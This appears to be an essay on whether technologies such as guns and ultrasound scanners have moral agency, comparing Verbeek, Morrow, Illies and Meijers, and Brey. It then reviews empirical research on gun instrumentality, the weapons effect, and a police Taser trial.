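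Verbeek replies that Peterson wrongly assumes that only human intentions can make a technology morally significant. This reply doesn't explain why mountains are different from technologies. Verbeek's remark that technologies have an "intentional future" is more helpful. People can redesign a scanner or change how clinics use it, but they can't redesign the Matterhorn. This is a good reason for ethicists to pay more attention to scanners than to mountains, but not a good reason to think that scanners have intentions.

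Arzroomchilar and Novotný make a similar objection. They imagine that Mary kills a man she hates, either with a gun from her car or with a sharp stone from the ground. If Mary and the gun together are a moral agent, so are Mary and the stone. Verbeek could probably accept this, since Mary has made the stone into a weapon. He would find it harder to answer their point that binoculars help to determine what someone can see, but only the person is looking. In the same way, a gun or a scan may be a condition of a decision without being part of the person who decides.

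Verbeek attributes a shooting to the person and the gun together, but also says that this takes nothing away from human responsibility. Peterson's second objection is that this commits Verbeek to two agents for one shot, the person and the person-plus-gun. Verbeek replies that his position is much simpler. He holds that people can recognise that a device helped to shape their action and still take responsibility for it. This is surely right, but someone who thought that the person was the only agent would say the same.

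Van de Poel accuses Verbeek of the fallacy of division, which means assuming that parts have all the properties of the whole. I can think, but it doesn't follow that my leg can. Verbeek answers that a thing can share in moral agency without being a moral agent, though he doesn't explain what sharing in it involves. Even if a person and a gun together form an agent, it also doesn't follow that the person alone isn't one.

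The most general complaint is that Verbeek has changed the meaning of his terms. Peterson compares his use of "freedom" and "agency" to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Verbeek replies that his concept of freedom comes from Isaiah Berlin and Foucault, and that philosophers have always developed new concepts.

That is a fair defence of his definition of freedom, but it works less well for agency. People who ask whether a gun is a moral agent usually want to know whether it could be answerable for a death, and Verbeek agrees that it couldn't. If "moral agency" now means everything that goes into a moral decision, he is right that human beings don't have it by themselves, but few people would have denied this. The term used to mean something the gunman has and the gun lacks, and we would still need a word for that.

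Peterson's third objection concerns virtue ethics, which asks more about how to live than about which acts are right. Verbeek thinks this approach suits his theory particularly well. But Peterson says that if the moral agent is the person and the gun together, that combination must have a life, which could be virtuous or not. Verbeek doesn't address this in his reply. He could say that it is the person who lives a good or bad life, surrounded by devices, but this would again make the person the agent.

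### How technologies change moral beliefs

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, build on Verbeek's observations without relying on his theory of agency. They ask how technologies change *social morality*, meaning what people believe to be good or right and how they act on it. They leave open whether technologies change what is actually good or right, and so avoid Peterson and Spahn's objection about confusing the origin of beliefs with their justification.

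They describe six ways in which a technology can change moral beliefs and habits. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other within a relationship, shift the balance of power, or change how people perceive things. Verbeek's ultrasound example includes most of these. The scan gives parents new options, brings fathers closer to the pregnancy, leads people to expect more of mothers, gives professionals more control, and changes how the fetus appears.

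Danaher and Sætra also explain how a new option can turn something that needed no justification into a moral choice. Before mobile phones, nobody could reach you when you were out, and you didn't have to apologise for it. Now people who don't answer may have to explain themselves. Expectant parents who refuse a scan may have to do the same, although much more depends on their decision.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that this account leaves out moral concepts. Their example, which Danaher and Sætra also discuss, is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had irreversibly stopped functioning. This gave doctors a new option, but they still had to decide whether such a patient was alive. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee published a report that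 helped establish the concept of *brain death*, which people then used to justify disconnecting these patients and taking their organs for transplants.

Similarly, after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, people argued about who should be allowed to use the technique, and many appealed to a right of *reproductive autonomy*. Hopster and colleagues conclude that a technology often affects morality through the concepts people use to describe the situations it creates. They distinguish three versions of this claim. The weak version is that concepts are often involved when technology changes morality. The moderate version is that they always are. On this view, a new habit of replying promptly to messages becomes a moral change only when people start to think of it as something like a duty. The strong version adds that the concepts themselves must change. Hopster and colleagues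 find the moderate version plausible but don't try to prove it. The examples of brain death and reproductive autonomy support only the weak one.

Old concepts can also slow moral change. Hopster and colleagues mention people who still apply "moral agency" only to human beings, and so refuse to extend it to robots and AI systems. Verbeek's proposal would change the same concept, which raises the question of what the change would achieve. The concept of brain death allowed doctors to justify things they couldn't easily have justified before. Verbeek says his concept of agency allows designers and users to take responsibility for how devices influence people. But van de Poel largely agrees with Verbeek's practical conclusions and reaches them without redefining agency.

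## Influence without agency: costs, options and moral factors

Verbeek and his critics agree about much of what scanners and guns do, but disagree mainly about whether to call it agency. Several philosophers who keep the word "agent" for people have tried to describe the influence of artefacts in detail, but they differ over what an artefact changes.

### When nobody has bad motives

In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) argues against a version of the neutrality thesis that concerns the effects of technologies rather than values inside objects. On this version, a technology can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences or act out of ignorance, and it can do more good than harm only if they have decent preferences, or have vicious ones and don't know what they are doing.

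A preference is vicious if we may condemn someone just for having it, as we may condemn someone who wants an innocent person to suffer. Morrow calls all other preferences "minimally decent", a low standard that people can meet even if they won't make large sacrifices for strangers or can't keep to a diet.

Even technologies with terrible effects are consistent with this thesis. It is hard to imagine an innocent use for the Nazi gas chambers, but nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. The inventors and users of thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects, didn't know about the harm. Morrow even offers a general argument for the thesis. If users know that an effect will be bad, they are vicious for wanting it, and if they don't know, their ignorance is to blame.

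The weakness of that argument is that it considers only one user at a time and equates knowing about an effect with wanting it. Many people's choices can also add up to a harm that none of them wants and none could prevent alone.

Morrow explains how this happens by describing an invention as something that lowers the cost of reaching a goal. Costs include time, effort and emotional strain as well as money, and a goal that used to be impossible counts as having had an infinite cost. For example, Iris loves musicals but lives three hours from New York, so she goes to her local theatre because a Broadway show would mean six hours of travelling. When a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes haven't changed.

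An invention can also make things harder for people who don't use it. When large farms adopted the mechanical tomato harvester, the price of tomatoes fell, and small growers had to pick more of them by hand to earn the same money.

### Two neighbours and a gun

First, lower costs can lead decent people to do harm by creating a *collective action problem*, in which everyone in a group would be better off if most of them held back, but each does better by not holding back. Morrow's main example is fishing. A large fishery is difficult to overfish with traditional methods but easy to overfish with industrial ones. Once the other boats are taking too much, a crew that limits its own catch loses money without saving the fish. Nuclear weapons created a similar problem. Any country could become a great power by building an arsenal if no one else had one, but annihilation became more likely if all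 the great powers built them.

The same reasoning applies to handguns. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Ann and Bob are neighbours who don't entirely trust each other, and each has to decide whether to carry a gun. Before we subtract the cost of the gun, each of them values the possible situations as follows:

- being the only one with a gun: 13
- neither having a gun: 10
- both having guns, so that any quarrel could be fatal: 8
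- being the only one without a gun: 4

The cost covers the price, the paperwork and the nuisance of carrying it.

| What they do | If carrying costs 5 | If carrying costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither carries | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 10, Bob 10 |
| Only Ann carries | Ann 8, Bob 4 | Ann 12, Bob 4 |
| Only Bob carries | Ann 4, Bob 8 | Ann 4, Bob 12 |
| Both carry | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 7, Bob 7 |

When carrying a gun costs 5, Ann does better without one whatever Bob does. She gets 10 instead of 8 if he is unarmed, and 4 instead of 3 if he is armed. The same is true of Bob, so neither carries. When the cost falls to 1, she does better with a gun whatever he does. She gets 12 instead of 10 if he is unarmed, and 7 instead of 4 if he is armed. The same is true of Bob, so both carry, and each ends up with 7 instead of 10.

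The two value safety and fear each other exactly as much as before, and neither has become more aggressive or selfish. Both would gain from a tax of 4 on carrying guns, which neither would have to pay.

The example shows only that cheaper guns *could* leave decent people worse off. If armed neighbours deterred each other so well that both having guns was worth 12 to each before costs, cheap guns would leave each with 11, which is better than 10. We would need evidence about real neighbours to know which numbers are closer to the truth.

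### Short-sighted choices

The second way needs only one person. Most people give less weight to future benefits than to present ones, often so much less that they make themselves worse off in the long run. Morrow's example is television, which is entertaining straight away, while learning an instrument is often frustrating at first and rewarding later.

Suppose (with invented numbers again) that an evening of practice is worth 1 now and 10 next year, and that someone counts next year's benefits at 30 per cent of their value. Practice then seems worth 4 to this person, who chooses it over an idle evening worth 2. Once television exists and an evening of it is worth 5, the same person watches television, although practice would have been worth 11 in total.

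The two problems can make each other worse. As more people stay at home with their televisions, community meetings become less rewarding for those who still go, which gives them a reason to stay at home too.

### Are these preferences really innocent?

A defender of neutrality could say that refusing to sacrifice anything for the common good is a vice, and so is excessive impatience. Morrow replies that morality can demand only so much of us, and hardly demands a sacrifice that would achieve almost nothing. Morrow also argues that impatience is a weakness but not obviously a moral failing.

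The other reply is that, even if these are faults, nearly everyone has them. A thesis that holds only for perfectly moral and rational people isn't worth much. Defending it this way would be like saying that nothing is wrong with a toxic insecticide and the problem is that people can be poisoned.

In a 2017 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher is less sure that the users are innocent. A fisherman who understands how overfishing works and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some blame. Danaher also thinks the neutrality thesis becomes too easy to defend if any ignorance is enough, since some ignorance is itself blameworthy.

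The strength of this objection depends on how much difference one person makes. The fisherman can fairly say that his restraint wouldn't save the fish. Ann can't say the same if she is the first to arm herself, because she gains 2 and Bob loses 6. If she arms herself because she expects Bob to do so, she is only avoiding the worst outcome, which is easier to excuse. In a town of many thousands, where one more gun hardly affects anyone, her position would be closer to the fisherman's. So the argument works better for large groups than for the pair in the table, although it is easiest to follow in the table.

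Morrow's model can also cover people with less innocent motives. Suppose someone would get a benefit *B* from doing something wrong, at a cost *C*, and that guilt would take away a further *P*. If the decent alternative is worth *D*, this person does wrong only when *B* − *C* − *P* is greater than *D*. An invention that lowers *C* can therefore lead the person to do wrong even if *B*, *P* and *D* stay the same.

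This gives a simple account of Latour's angry man, who wants revenge but can't get it until he fetches a gun. With the gun, he may do something he wouldn't have done before, even if his wish for revenge and his reluctance to hurt people haven't changed. Latour said that the man's goal changes, whereas on this account only his choice has to change. The man is partly to blame because he had a vicious wish, but we can describe the gun's contribution separately.

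Technology can also make good conduct easier. Danaher points out that agreements are easier to enforce when monitoring is easier. Ann and Bob might keep a promise to go unarmed if each could check on the other.

None of this makes inventors guilty. According to Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, Morrow's 2023 chapter, which uses social media as its main case, places responsibility mainly on designers. The earlier paper is more cautious and allows that society may do best to leave research mostly free, because nobody can foresee all of an invention's effects and fear of punishment would discourage engineers.

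### Action schemes

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers proposed a broader account in 2009 and developed it in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection. They recommend looking at all the actions open to a person, not just the one the person chooses. An *action scheme* is the set of actions available to a person or group in a given situation, together with how attractive each action is. Artefacts can add or remove actions, or make them more or less attractive.

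In their example, a doctor is driving to the hospital for a night shift and comes to a speed bump. She can still drive fast, but it has become less attractive because she might damage the car. What the bump does to her options also depends on three kinds of context:

- The *physical* context includes the height of the bump, how well the car brakes and the law of gravity.
- The *social* context includes traffic rules, the price of repairs and her duties at the hospital.
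- The *intentional* context includes her beliefs, desires and emotions. She has just quarrelled with her husband, and the car is precious to him. If she is angry enough, the bump may make her speed up.

The last possibility explains why designers often fail to predict what an artefact will do. Verbeek took this unpredictability as a sign that artefacts are partly independent of their makers. Illies and Meijers reply that politicians predict the effects of laws no better, and nobody thinks that a law is therefore an agent. They also object to attributing an action to a person and a pistol together, since we send only the person to prison.

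They then argue that people have two kinds of responsibility. *First-order responsibility* is the usual responsibility for an action and its results. *Second-order responsibility* is responsibility for how one's actions affect people's later options. A doctor who performs an ultrasound scan has first-order responsibility for doing it properly and giving the parents accurate information. The doctor and the engineers who developed the scanner also have second-order responsibility for the decisions that parents now face.

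This doesn't reduce the responsibility of the person who finally chooses, but second-order responsibility isn't always lighter. Illies and Meijers think Fagin, who trains children to steal in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, is worse than his pupil Oliver.

Engineers usually feel responsible for whether a product works and is safe when people follow the instructions. Second-order responsibility also includes considering what a design makes it easy to do. For example, an architect designing a home for the elderly should consider that small, well-lit rooms with comfortable chairs encourage residents to talk to each other.

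It can be hard to tell how much a building contributes to its residents' behaviour. Pruitt-Igoe, an American housing project of 2,870 flats, became so violent that the authorities demolished it after about twenty years. Some blamed its impersonal design, and others blamed poor construction, segregation and welfare rules that broke up families. Illies and Meijers suggest comparing different buildings where similar people live under the same laws.

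### Objections to action schemes

Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011) argued in *Action Schemes* that the original account was internally inconsistent, and suggested how to avoid the problem. Illies and Meijers answer two of their points. The first was that attractiveness seemed to be just a feeling. Illies and Meijers reply that the attractiveness of driving somewhere also depends on the cost and the time it takes. The second was that action schemes must really exist somewhere if they are to motivate people. They reply that an action scheme is only a list. The doctor's beliefs and desires motivate her, including her beliefs about what she can do. This seems a good answer, since a menu can affect what people order without being an extra force acting on them.

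Peterson and Spahn's more serious objection is to the original account's claim that a situation is better if people have a good option that they would otherwise lack. Suppose the Nazis had possessed a second, less cruel poison gas and never used it. It is absurd to say that this would have made their crimes any better. Similarly, Peterson and Spahn see no value in a wonderful source of clean energy if we are certain that nobody will ever use it.

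They are right about these cases, but in both we know in advance that nobody will take the good option. Illies and Meijers's own example of a good option is a first-aid kit in a car. The kit is worth having even if the driver never has an accident, because nobody knew that beforehand. We could therefore say that options are valuable because people may use them. We would then have to give up the idea that merely having a good option always makes a situation better, but designers don't need it.

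Peterson and Spahn also argue that second-order responsibility is really first-order responsibility, because changing someone's options is itself an action. They are right, so Illies and Meijers haven't found a new kind of responsibility. But the distinction is still useful for reminding engineers of a kind of consequence they might overlook.

Another objection is that storms and new volcanic islands also change people's options, so the account doesn't show what is special about artefacts. Illies and Meijers answer that responsibility arises only where someone's intentional action is involved. Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, but if it damages a nuclear power station, engineers are responsible for leaving people with enough options.

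### Moral factors

Philip Brey, in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, uses the term *moral factor* for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or how well people behave. Storms, speed bumps and people can all be moral factors, but only people are moral agents, because they can think about right and wrong and answer for what they do.

Moral factors differ in several ways:

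- They can be *positive* or *negative*, depending on whether they help people to uphold a moral principle or to violate it.
- They can be *intentional* or *accidental*. Somebody put a speed bump in the road to slow cars down, while a pothole may slow them down just as well by accident.
- They can affect *behaviour* or only *outcomes*. A flashing light gets drivers to wear seat belts. A computer network that gives some users extra capacity at random is unfair even if nobody behaves any differently.

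Some factors also contribute more than others, and an artefact is sometimes a major cause of what happens.

Brey calls the study of such factors *structural ethics*, and means it to supplement the ethics of individual conduct. For example, whether security cameras in a public square protect people's privacy depends on the software, the training of the operators, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. Any of these could be the easiest to improve.

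In explaining a murder, we would similarly mention that a gun was available and that other people encouraged the killer. Brey thinks these factors can affect how we judge the killer's responsibility, but none of the responsibility passes to the gun.

Brey is willing to say, as Verbeek does, that a person and an artefact together have agency, but he denies that the artefact therefore has some of it. Similarly, the salt in salty water isn't liquid, even though the mixture is. He makes a partial exception for artificial agents that can reason about moral questions, which he would call "quasi-moral agents" because they lack free will and can't feel blame or praise.

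One advantage of this vocabulary is that a factor is always positive or negative relative to some principle. The same gun can be a positive factor for the principle that people may defend themselves and a negative one for the principle that they shouldn't kill in anger. We don't have to decide which value is really in the gun, as theories of embodied value seem to require. But we still have to decide which principle matters more in a given case, and Brey's account includes no method for doing that or for measuring a factor's contribution. We can use the term "moral factor" to list causes, but to find out how much each one matters, we need something like Morrow's costs or a comparison of similar buildings.

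### Do these views disagree about anything?

Suppose a man shoots his neighbour in a quarrel that would have ended in a black eye if he had been unarmed. Pitt, Morrow, Illies and Meijers, Brey and Verbeek can all agree that the gun affected the outcome, that it had no intentions, and that only the man can be held responsible for the death. Miller asks whether claims about values in technology are just a figure of speech, and one could ask the same about much of the vocabulary in this debate.

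The positions may differ very little. Peterson and Spahn defend a *weak neutrality thesis*, according to which artefacts are never agents and never responsible, but can affect whether an action is right or wrong. If a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, it matters a great deal whether the suitcase contains a bomb. Brey could accept all of this and call the bomb a negative moral factor, yet he describes his own view as a rejection of neutrality.

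Pitt could also accept nearly everything in Morrow's 2013 paper. He denies that guns contain values, and the paper's argument is about the effects of technologies, so it doesn't need guns to contain any. (Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi report that Morrow's 2023 chapter goes further and defends the view that technologies have values built into them.) But Pitt couldn't easily keep his remark that "The culprit is people", because in a large enough group of Anns and Bobs there may be no culprit. Someone who looks for a culprit will want to punish or educate bad people, and neither will help if the people involved are already decent. A tax or an enforceable agreement might help. Pitt could still support the tax, but his way of describing the problem makes it easier to overlook.

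The choice between costs and action schemes can also affect what we can predict. Illies and Meijers note that energy-saving light bulbs led many people to leave their lights on for longer, because doing so had become cheap. Morrow replies that an economist with figures for supply and demand can work out in advance whether the extra use will cancel the saving. We can't work this out from a list of options, but such a list can include the doctor's anger at her husband, which few economists would have thought to measure.

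Morrow and Verbeek disagree partly about facts. Morrow assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the costs change. Verbeek thinks that artefacts also change how people see things and what they come to want, as when parents grow attached to a fetus they see on a screen. Each could be right about some artefacts, and a rough test for any particular one is to take it away. If only the costs had changed, people should go back to what they did before. If the fast train stopped running, Iris would presumably return to her local theatre, unless years of Broadway had made her enjoy it less.

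## Does having a gun change what people do?

Nobody can take every gun out of a city for a year to see how its quarrels end. But researchers have compared attacks with different weapons, put guns in front of angry students, and followed millions of Californians with and without handguns. Their results bear on three factual claims behind the philosophers' accounts of the gun:

1. *Substitution.* Without guns, the same people would kill the same victims by other means.
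2. *Instrumentality.* Without guns, many of the same attacks would happen, but fewer victims would die.
3. *A change in the person.* Having a gun in the hand or nearby alters what people perceive, feel or intend.

If attackers without guns always killed by other means instead, the slogan would be true in its strongest sense, because taking the gun away would save nobody. But this view is awkward for many people who use the slogan, because if a gun gives an attacker no advantage over a knife, it is hard to see why it should give a defender much of one.

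Instrumentality would support Brey's description of guns as moral factors and Klenk's emphasis on what artefacts enable people to do. Pitt can accept instrumentality too, since a tool can be very effective for killing without containing any values.

Latour describes a man who only wanted to injure somebody but wants to kill once he is holding a gun. For this to happen, holding the gun must change him. Verbeek's view also depends on such a change, unless it means only that an armed man is able to shoot. Even if guns do change people, that wouldn't refute Pitt, but it would count against the NRA's view of gun owners.

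A rise in attacks wouldn't by itself show such a change, because guns could also lead to more attacks by making attacks easier, as Morrow's account allows.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who studied homicides in Philadelphia, made the substitution claim in 1958. He thought few fatal shootings would be avoided if no gun were at hand, since the offender would "select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal". Ten years later the law professor Frank Zimring, in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, checked this against Chicago police records for 1965 to 1967.

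Zimring granted that some killers would kill even without a gun, such as a gangland assassin who might use dynamite instead. But few Chicago homicides were of this kind. In 1967, 82% of them grew out of altercations about things like money, drink or domestic matters, and most of the victims knew their killers. In 54% of cases the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. About 70% of those shot dead had only one wound, although most guns hold several rounds. Zimring inferred that many killers had ambiguous intentions, in that they meant to hurt someone or win a fight and risked killing without being set on it.

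He then compared how often attacks ended in death. Over the three years, the police recorded 16,127 non-fatal knife attacks and 391 knife killings. They recorded 5,583 non-fatal gun attacks and 777 gun killings. Gun attacks were therefore about five times as likely to end in death, with 12.2 deaths per 100 attacks compared with 2.4 for knives.

One objection is that people who attack with knives may be less serious about killing. To test this, Zimring looked at where victims were wounded in attacks over four weeks in late 1967. About 70% of knife attacks left a wound in a vital area such as the chest, abdomen, head or back, compared with 56% of gun attacks. He also tried assumptions that favoured the objection as much as possible, counting every gun attack as seriously meant but a knife attack only if the blade had punctured a vital area. The gun attacks were still two and a half times as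 likely to be fatal.

This answers the objection well, but not completely. The location of a wound is an imperfect guide to what the attacker wanted, especially when a bullet missed altogether. Attackers also chose their own weapons, and someone who has decided to kill has a reason to get a gun. Zimring wrote that the effect of removing guns would be "quite substantial", but he called that phrase a hedge and said he could conclude no more from the data.

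Reason (1977), a libertarian magazine, cited two critics who rejected his method and suggested that Americans may be bad with knives. On this view, people hesitate to rely on a knife unless their culture regards it as the best weapon. If so, knife attacks might become deadlier once guns were gone. That is possible, so we can't assume that the rate of 2.4 deaths per 100 knife attacks would stay the same. But knife attacks would have to become about five times as deadly to match gun attacks.

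### Deaths per 100 assaults

The substitution claim is easier to judge if we take 100 gun assaults like those in Chicago and suppose that no guns had been available. The first two rows of the table use Zimring's rates, and the others combine those rates with invented assumptions about the attackers.

| What the attackers do | Deaths |
|---|---|
| All use guns, as they did | 12.2 |
| All use knives, with the usual results | 2.4 |
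| Half use knives and half don't attack at all | 1.2 |
| A quarter of the killers would kill anyway, and everyone else uses a knife | 5.4 |
| Half of the killers would kill anyway, and everyone else uses a knife | 8.4 |

In the last row, for example, about 6.1 of the 12.2 killers are determined enough to kill without a gun. The other 93.9 attackers use knives and kill at the ordinary rate for knives, which adds about 2.3 deaths. So even if half of the killers would succeed without a gun, nearly a third of the victims would live.

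The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked experts on gun policy what share of prevented gun homicides would become homicides by other means. Braga and Cook (2018) report the answers in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. Applied to Chicago, 20% means 2.4 deaths, the same number we get if every attacker switches to a knife. The 90% estimate means 11 deaths, which would require nearly all the killers to be determined to kill, or knife attacks to become more than four times as deadly as they were.

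Deaths could also stay the same if attacks became more common because victims no longer had guns to defend themselves with. About 500 knife attacks would have to replace every 100 gun attacks, which seems a lot to expect from the loss of deterrence. Still, the figures come from one city in the 1960s, and surgeons have since become better at saving people with either kind of wound.

### Small and large bullets in Boston

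Comparing guns with other guns avoids some of the difficulty about choice of weapon. Zimring did this in 1972 and found that the chance of death rose with the gun's calibre, roughly the width of its bullet. He coined the term *instrumentality* for the effect of the weapon itself.

Braga and Cook repeated the comparison with better records. They examined criminal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014, using nearly all the fatal cases and a random sample of the others, for a total of 220 people who died and 291 who survived. Police had established the calibre in 367 of these cases. The comparison depends on calibre being more or less accidental. If determined killers chose bigger guns, we couldn't tell whether the bullet or the determination made the difference. So Braga and Cook first checked whether calibre was related to anything else they could observe, including the motive, the victim's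 age and criminal record, the number of shots, and the number and location of the wounds. They found no significant connection.

The likelihood of death did rise with calibre. Compared with small-calibre guns such as the .22, the odds of dying were about 2.3 times as high with medium calibres such as the 9 mm, and 4.5 times as high with large ones such as the .45. The odds are the number who died divided by the number who lived, so 4.5 times the odds doesn't mean 4.5 times the probability. Braga and Cook estimated that there would have been 39.5% fewer gun homicides if every gun had been small-calibre and nothing else had changed.

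The size of the effect depends on the statistical adjustments. In the raw counts, 60 people shot with large-calibre guns died and 33 survived, while 23 shot with small-calibre guns died and 38 survived. The odds of death were three times as high with large calibres, which is still a large difference but smaller than the adjusted figure of 4.5. The study has other limits, some of which Braga and Cook list. It covers one city and only shootings known to the police, and some shooters may have been more skilled or determined in ways the records don't show.

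The Boston study goes further and says that whether the victim lives is "to a large extent a matter of chance". But its figures are also consistent with intention playing a large part. Of the people who died, 65% had more than one wound, compared with 27% of the survivors, and attackers fired more shots on average in the fatal cases. Someone who keeps firing may well be trying harder to kill. The study gives strong evidence that the weapon affects whether a shooting victim dies, but it doesn't show that calibre matters more than intention.

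This evidence also doesn't show whether a bigger gun makes anyone want to kill. The argument for instrumentality works only because shooters with large guns seem to have behaved like those with small ones, so stronger evidence for it here means weaker support for Latour's claim that a gun changes its user's goal.

### Guns on the table

Psychologists have tested more directly whether guns make people aggressive. *Weapons effect* (Kennedy, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage carried out in 1967. They recruited 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student received either one or seven electric shocks from a peer, and could then give as many shocks as he liked in return. Some students sat at a table with guns on it, supposedly left over from another experiment, and others saw badminton racquets. Students who had received seven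 shocks and could see the guns gave the most shocks. Berkowitz and LePage concluded that the guns had made angry people more aggressive, which became known as the *weapons effect*.

Other psychologists soon had trouble repeating the original result. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard lists three failed replications from 1971 and 1972 in *The weapons priming effect pt 2* (2016). In Sweden in 1975, Ann Frodi found that boys who saw weapons gave more shocks. But according to Kennedy, it made no difference whether the boys were angry, so this didn't match the original pattern.

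In 1990 Carlson and colleagues combined the results of the early experiments in a meta-analysis. When weapons were the only aggressive thing participants saw, the average effect on aggression was close to zero. Hilgard recalculated it as 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from a moderate decrease to a moderate increase. The groups typically had only about eleven people each.

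To explain this, Carlson and colleagues suggested that the guns made unsuspecting participants more aggressive and inhibited those who guessed the experiment's purpose or worried about being judged, so the two effects cancelled out. Hilgard couldn't reproduce this division from the published tables. The explanation also fits badly with one of the early replications. Kennedy writes that Monte Page and Rich Scheidt got the effect only when participants were fairly sophisticated, knew why the guns were there and weren't apprehensive. That looks more like participants trying to do what the experimenter wanted than guns making them aggressive.

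Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman published a much larger meta-analysis, *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals* (2018), which covered 78 studies and 7,668 people. On average across these studies, seeing weapons increased aggressive thoughts, aggressive behaviour and the tendency to interpret others as hostile, but not anger. But journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so an average of published studies will usually be too high. When Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman corrected for this using several methods, some of the effects no longer held up, and they concluded that the literature overestimates the weapons effect for some outcomes.

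The evidence has since weakened. According to Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged*, the journal attached an expression of concern to the meta-analysis after its authors discovered errors affecting at least one main conclusion. Benjamin then urged "considerably more caution" about the effect on behaviour.

Benjamin has since become one of the effect's main critics. *Revisiting the weapons effect database* (Benjamin, 2019) divided the experiments on provoked participants by who had done them. It found larger effects, and more signs of missing negative results, in studies by Berkowitz's former students and co-authors than in studies by independent researchers. *The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation* (Benjamin, 2021) examined the original claim that guns affect people who are already angry. It found only six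 studies that had tested this properly, three of which had found nothing significant. If the effect is real, the p-values in the other three should cluster near zero, but Benjamin found no sign that they did. Three studies are too few to settle much, and the same test couldn't show that the evidence was worthless.

Experiments on aggressive thoughts have usually given more consistent results. In some, for example, participants read aggressive words slightly faster after seeing pictures of weapons. But Benjamin (2024), in *Postscript to the Preceding*, points out that almost all of these experiments come from one small circle of researchers, including himself, who used very similar methods. He knows of only one independent replication, an unpublished master's thesis.

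Not everyone has changed their mind. *The Weapons Effect*, a chapter listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, says that simply seeing a weapon can increase aggression in men and women, whether or not they have been provoked, and even when the weapon is a toy. Benjamin's re-analyses are blog posts, and he calls some of them preliminary. They still deserve some weight, because he ran two of the supporting experiments himself and believed in the effect for years.

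Even a solid weapons effect wouldn't tell us much about killing. After lawyers cited his work in a court case about guns, Benjamin (2021) objected in *A weapons effect-related pet peeve* that the aggression measured in laboratories was fairly mild and that nobody could reasonably infer gun violence from it. Unlike the man in Latour's story, who fetches a gun because he wants revenge, the students in the experiments hadn't gone looking for a gun, and most didn't pick one up. Even if the guns didn't make the students more aggressive, having a gun could still change someone like him.

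What a gun means to people may also matter. Bartholow (2005) and others argued that guns make only those people who associate them with aggression more aggressive, and compared hunters with people who didn't hunt. According to Kennedy, hunters reacted more aggressively to assault rifles than to hunting rifles. This would fit the contrast between Canada, who felt like a superhero with his gun, and Miller, whose rifle felt like a broomstick. It also fits DeCosse's suggestion that owning a gun can gradually form habits, which may be violent in one owner and careful in another. A habit that takes years to form wouldn't show up in an hour-long experiment, so this version of the claim remains mostly untested.

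### Holding a gun and seeing one

Verbeek's theory predicts an effect on perception, and Jessica Witt and James Brockmole looked for one in 2012. According to Colorado State University (2012), students looked at pictures of people and said whether each was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a shoe. They were more inclined to see a gun when they were holding a toy gun than when they were holding a rubber ball. Witt's explanation was that "your ability to respond influences what you see". A gun elsewhere in the room didn't produce the same bias, so the effect seemed to come from holding one.

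The original experiments were small, and one had only 38 participants. In a later replication at Colorado State, 212 students did a similar task with a toy gun and a kitchen spatula. The measure of bias used for the original result did not differ between the two objects. But students responded to a shoe about 6 milliseconds more slowly, relative to a gun, when they held the toy gun than when they held the spatula. Their accuracy also shifted by about 1.4 percentage points in the same direction. At first only students who had never used a gun seemed to slow down in this way, but in another group, tested with a more realistic gun, experienced users did too.

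This is probably the best experimental evidence that holding a gun changes something in a person, but the effect is very small and may have more to do with how quickly people prepare a response than with how things look to them. It might occasionally cause a police officer who has to decide in an instant to make a fatal mistake. In a quarrel that lasts several minutes, 6 milliseconds seems very unlikely to matter. The effect also concerns mistaking an object such as a shoe for a gun, which is different from wanting to kill the person holding it.

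### How other people respond

A weapon can also affect a quarrel by changing how other people see the person holding it. In *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*, Moser, Ellk and colleagues (2025) told 476 people that a man enjoyed cooking and showed them a photograph of him. Half saw him holding a kitchen knife. The others saw him empty-handed, with the knife in a separate picture beside him. Those who saw him holding the knife rated him angrier (4.4 rather than 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 9) and more unpleasant.

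*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a different weapon in real encounters. The trial tested Tasers, which give electric shocks, with the City of London police. On some shifts, chosen at random, one of the officers visibly carried a Taser. Officers on those shifts used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without one. According to The Independent's *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*, officers drew the Tasers nine times in a year and fired them twice, so most of the extra force must have been something other than Taser use, such as restraint or handcuffing.

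It isn't certain whether the Tasers changed the officers' behaviour or the suspects'. Carrying a Taser may have made officers more confident or more forceful. But unarmed officers who accompanied a colleague with a Taser also used force 19% more often. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the trial, Ariel thinks suspects became more aggressive when they saw the weapon and officers responded to that. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

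The random assignment makes this better evidence than most studies of guns can offer. But the study tested police officers with Tasers, so its results may not apply to neighbours in a dispute where one has a gun. If the explanation is right, a weapon may make an encounter more violent in a way that neither the NRA nor Latour describes, by making the other person afraid or angry, even if what the armed person wants hasn't changed.

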